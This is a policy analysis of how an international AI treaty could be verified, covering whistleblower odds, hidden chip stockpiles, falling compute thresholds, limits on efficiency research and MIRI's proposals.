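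The chance that someone reports a secret site depends on how many people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The 1% is only an illustration, and a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely could make it much lower.

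Human sources, like satellites, become less reliable as training requires less compute, because smaller projects need fewer people. Baker and colleagues add that automation could shrink the teams further. AI models already write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a secret project may soon need very few engineers, though it would still need managers and people to maintain the building.

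Intelligence agencies are the most useful option against a state that refuses to cooperate, because they can recruit sources and intercept messages without its consent. But their findings are hard to share. Before confronting Iran over its enrichment plant near Qom, the United States, Britain and France had to prepare a detailed briefing for the IAEA and reveal sensitive information to Russia, China and Germany. An AI project could finish its training run in the time it takes to persuade other governments.

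### How many chips could escape

MIRI has published a response to the objection that states would cheat on its draft treaty. The author expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, but guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. No calculation supports this range, but it is still useful because MIRI supports a strict agreement and so has little reason to exaggerate how many chips inspectors would miss.

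| Hidden chips | Power | Training compute in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 13 MW | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 500,000 H100s | 650 MW | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The first figure is 10,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds. Even at the low end of the range, a state could do more than 100 times the computation the treaty allows for a single run, enough for about 20 training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's. A single site holding all those chips would be just above the size at which satellites can probably recognise a data center, but the owner could divide the chips among several smaller sites.

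MIRI hopes that the number of hidden chips will fall as they wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how fast. Gains from better algorithms would probably outpace the losses. If efficiency improved only 2× a year, half the hidden chips would have to fail every year just to keep the project's effective compute constant, and at 10× a year, 90% would have to fail.

Supporters of an agreement can reasonably reply that a state that signed it would take an enormous risk by cheating. MIRI expects leaders who fear extinction to respond with anything from sanctions to the destruction of data centers. A cheat would also have to evade several kinds of detection at once. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including chip security features, external sensors, whistleblowers and intelligence. If each of three independent methods had only a 50% chance of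 exposing a project, the project would have a 12.5% chance of evading all three.

Baker and colleagues judge that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they say it's unclear how well the human ones would work. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

MIRI says the main obstacle is political will, not physical impossibility. One reader asked how an agreement would stop a drug cartel, which has plenty of money and might recruit unemployed researchers. MIRI replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people know how to train frontier models, and that most existing chips would stay in legal use under supervision. This answer is reasonable while dangerous training needs thousands of chips, but it gets weaker as that number falls, because a few dozen chips are far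 easier to smuggle.

### Lowering compute thresholds over time

To keep covering the same capabilities, a treaty's compute limit has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP within three years. At 3× a year, it would have to fall that far in just over six years. Three H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in 100 days.

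Lowering the limit preserves its legal purpose but doesn't help anyone find violations. It also puts more universities and ordinary businesses under the rules, most of which have no interest in dangerous models. Scher and Thiergart warn that if gaming computers eventually became good enough, monitoring them could seriously invade people's privacy. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

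A falling limit therefore works best as a temporary measure, while inspectors can still monitor most of the relevant chips. Governments could also start with a limit well below what they currently consider dangerous, as MIRI proposes. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, each factor of ten in that margin delays the need to lower the limit by one year.

### Restricting research into efficiency

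Slowing algorithmic progress would keep every other method useful for longer. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, but MIRI concedes that it doesn't yet have a precise definition of this research. To check compliance, MIRI suggests placing auditors inside companies that used to do such research. The US government already does something similar at nuclear power plants, with two resident inspectors at each.

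Limiting access to chips would not be enough to stop algorithmic progress. MIRI cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. About two-thirds also used less than 10^22 FLOP in experiments. Limits on chips would therefore have prevented only about a third of the innovations. If all the innovations contributed equally, progress of 10× a year would slow to about 4.6×.

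The effect could be larger if researchers need big training runs to show that new methods work. MIRI proposes that anyone training with more than 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips submit their code, so inspectors can check that it uses only approved techniques. A researcher could still invent a method on a small machine, but would need hidden chips to test it at scale.

Monitoring researchers may work better than monitoring their computers. MIRI cites an estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. Its author guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that would slow progress from 10× a year to about 2.2×, and a capability first trained at 100 MW would take nearly four years to fall below 1 MW instead of 1.7.

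That guess depends on people still doing most of the important work. MIRI acknowledges that verification would become much harder if widely available AI systems could do the research themselves. Restrictions would then have to cover what existing models do, including copies that anyone can download. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so a government that wants to restrict research has good reason to act early.

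### Preparing for capabilities that spread

Kemp argues that if nearly any state can build centrifuges in secret, institutions focused on controlling the technology will no longer be adequate. Tracking chips could likewise become inadequate for governing AI, even if it is done very well. Baker and colleagues note that imprecise verification stays useful for longer if society becomes more resilient, because an attacker then needs more compute to do serious harm. If better software security meant that attackers needed a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would offset a year in which algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold.

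MIRI discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a secret project might have, to learn what capabilities that project could achieve. The results would help governments choose a safe compute limit and decide which defences to build first. But the shadow project might itself create the system the treaty is meant to prevent, and MIRI takes no firm position on whether to run one.
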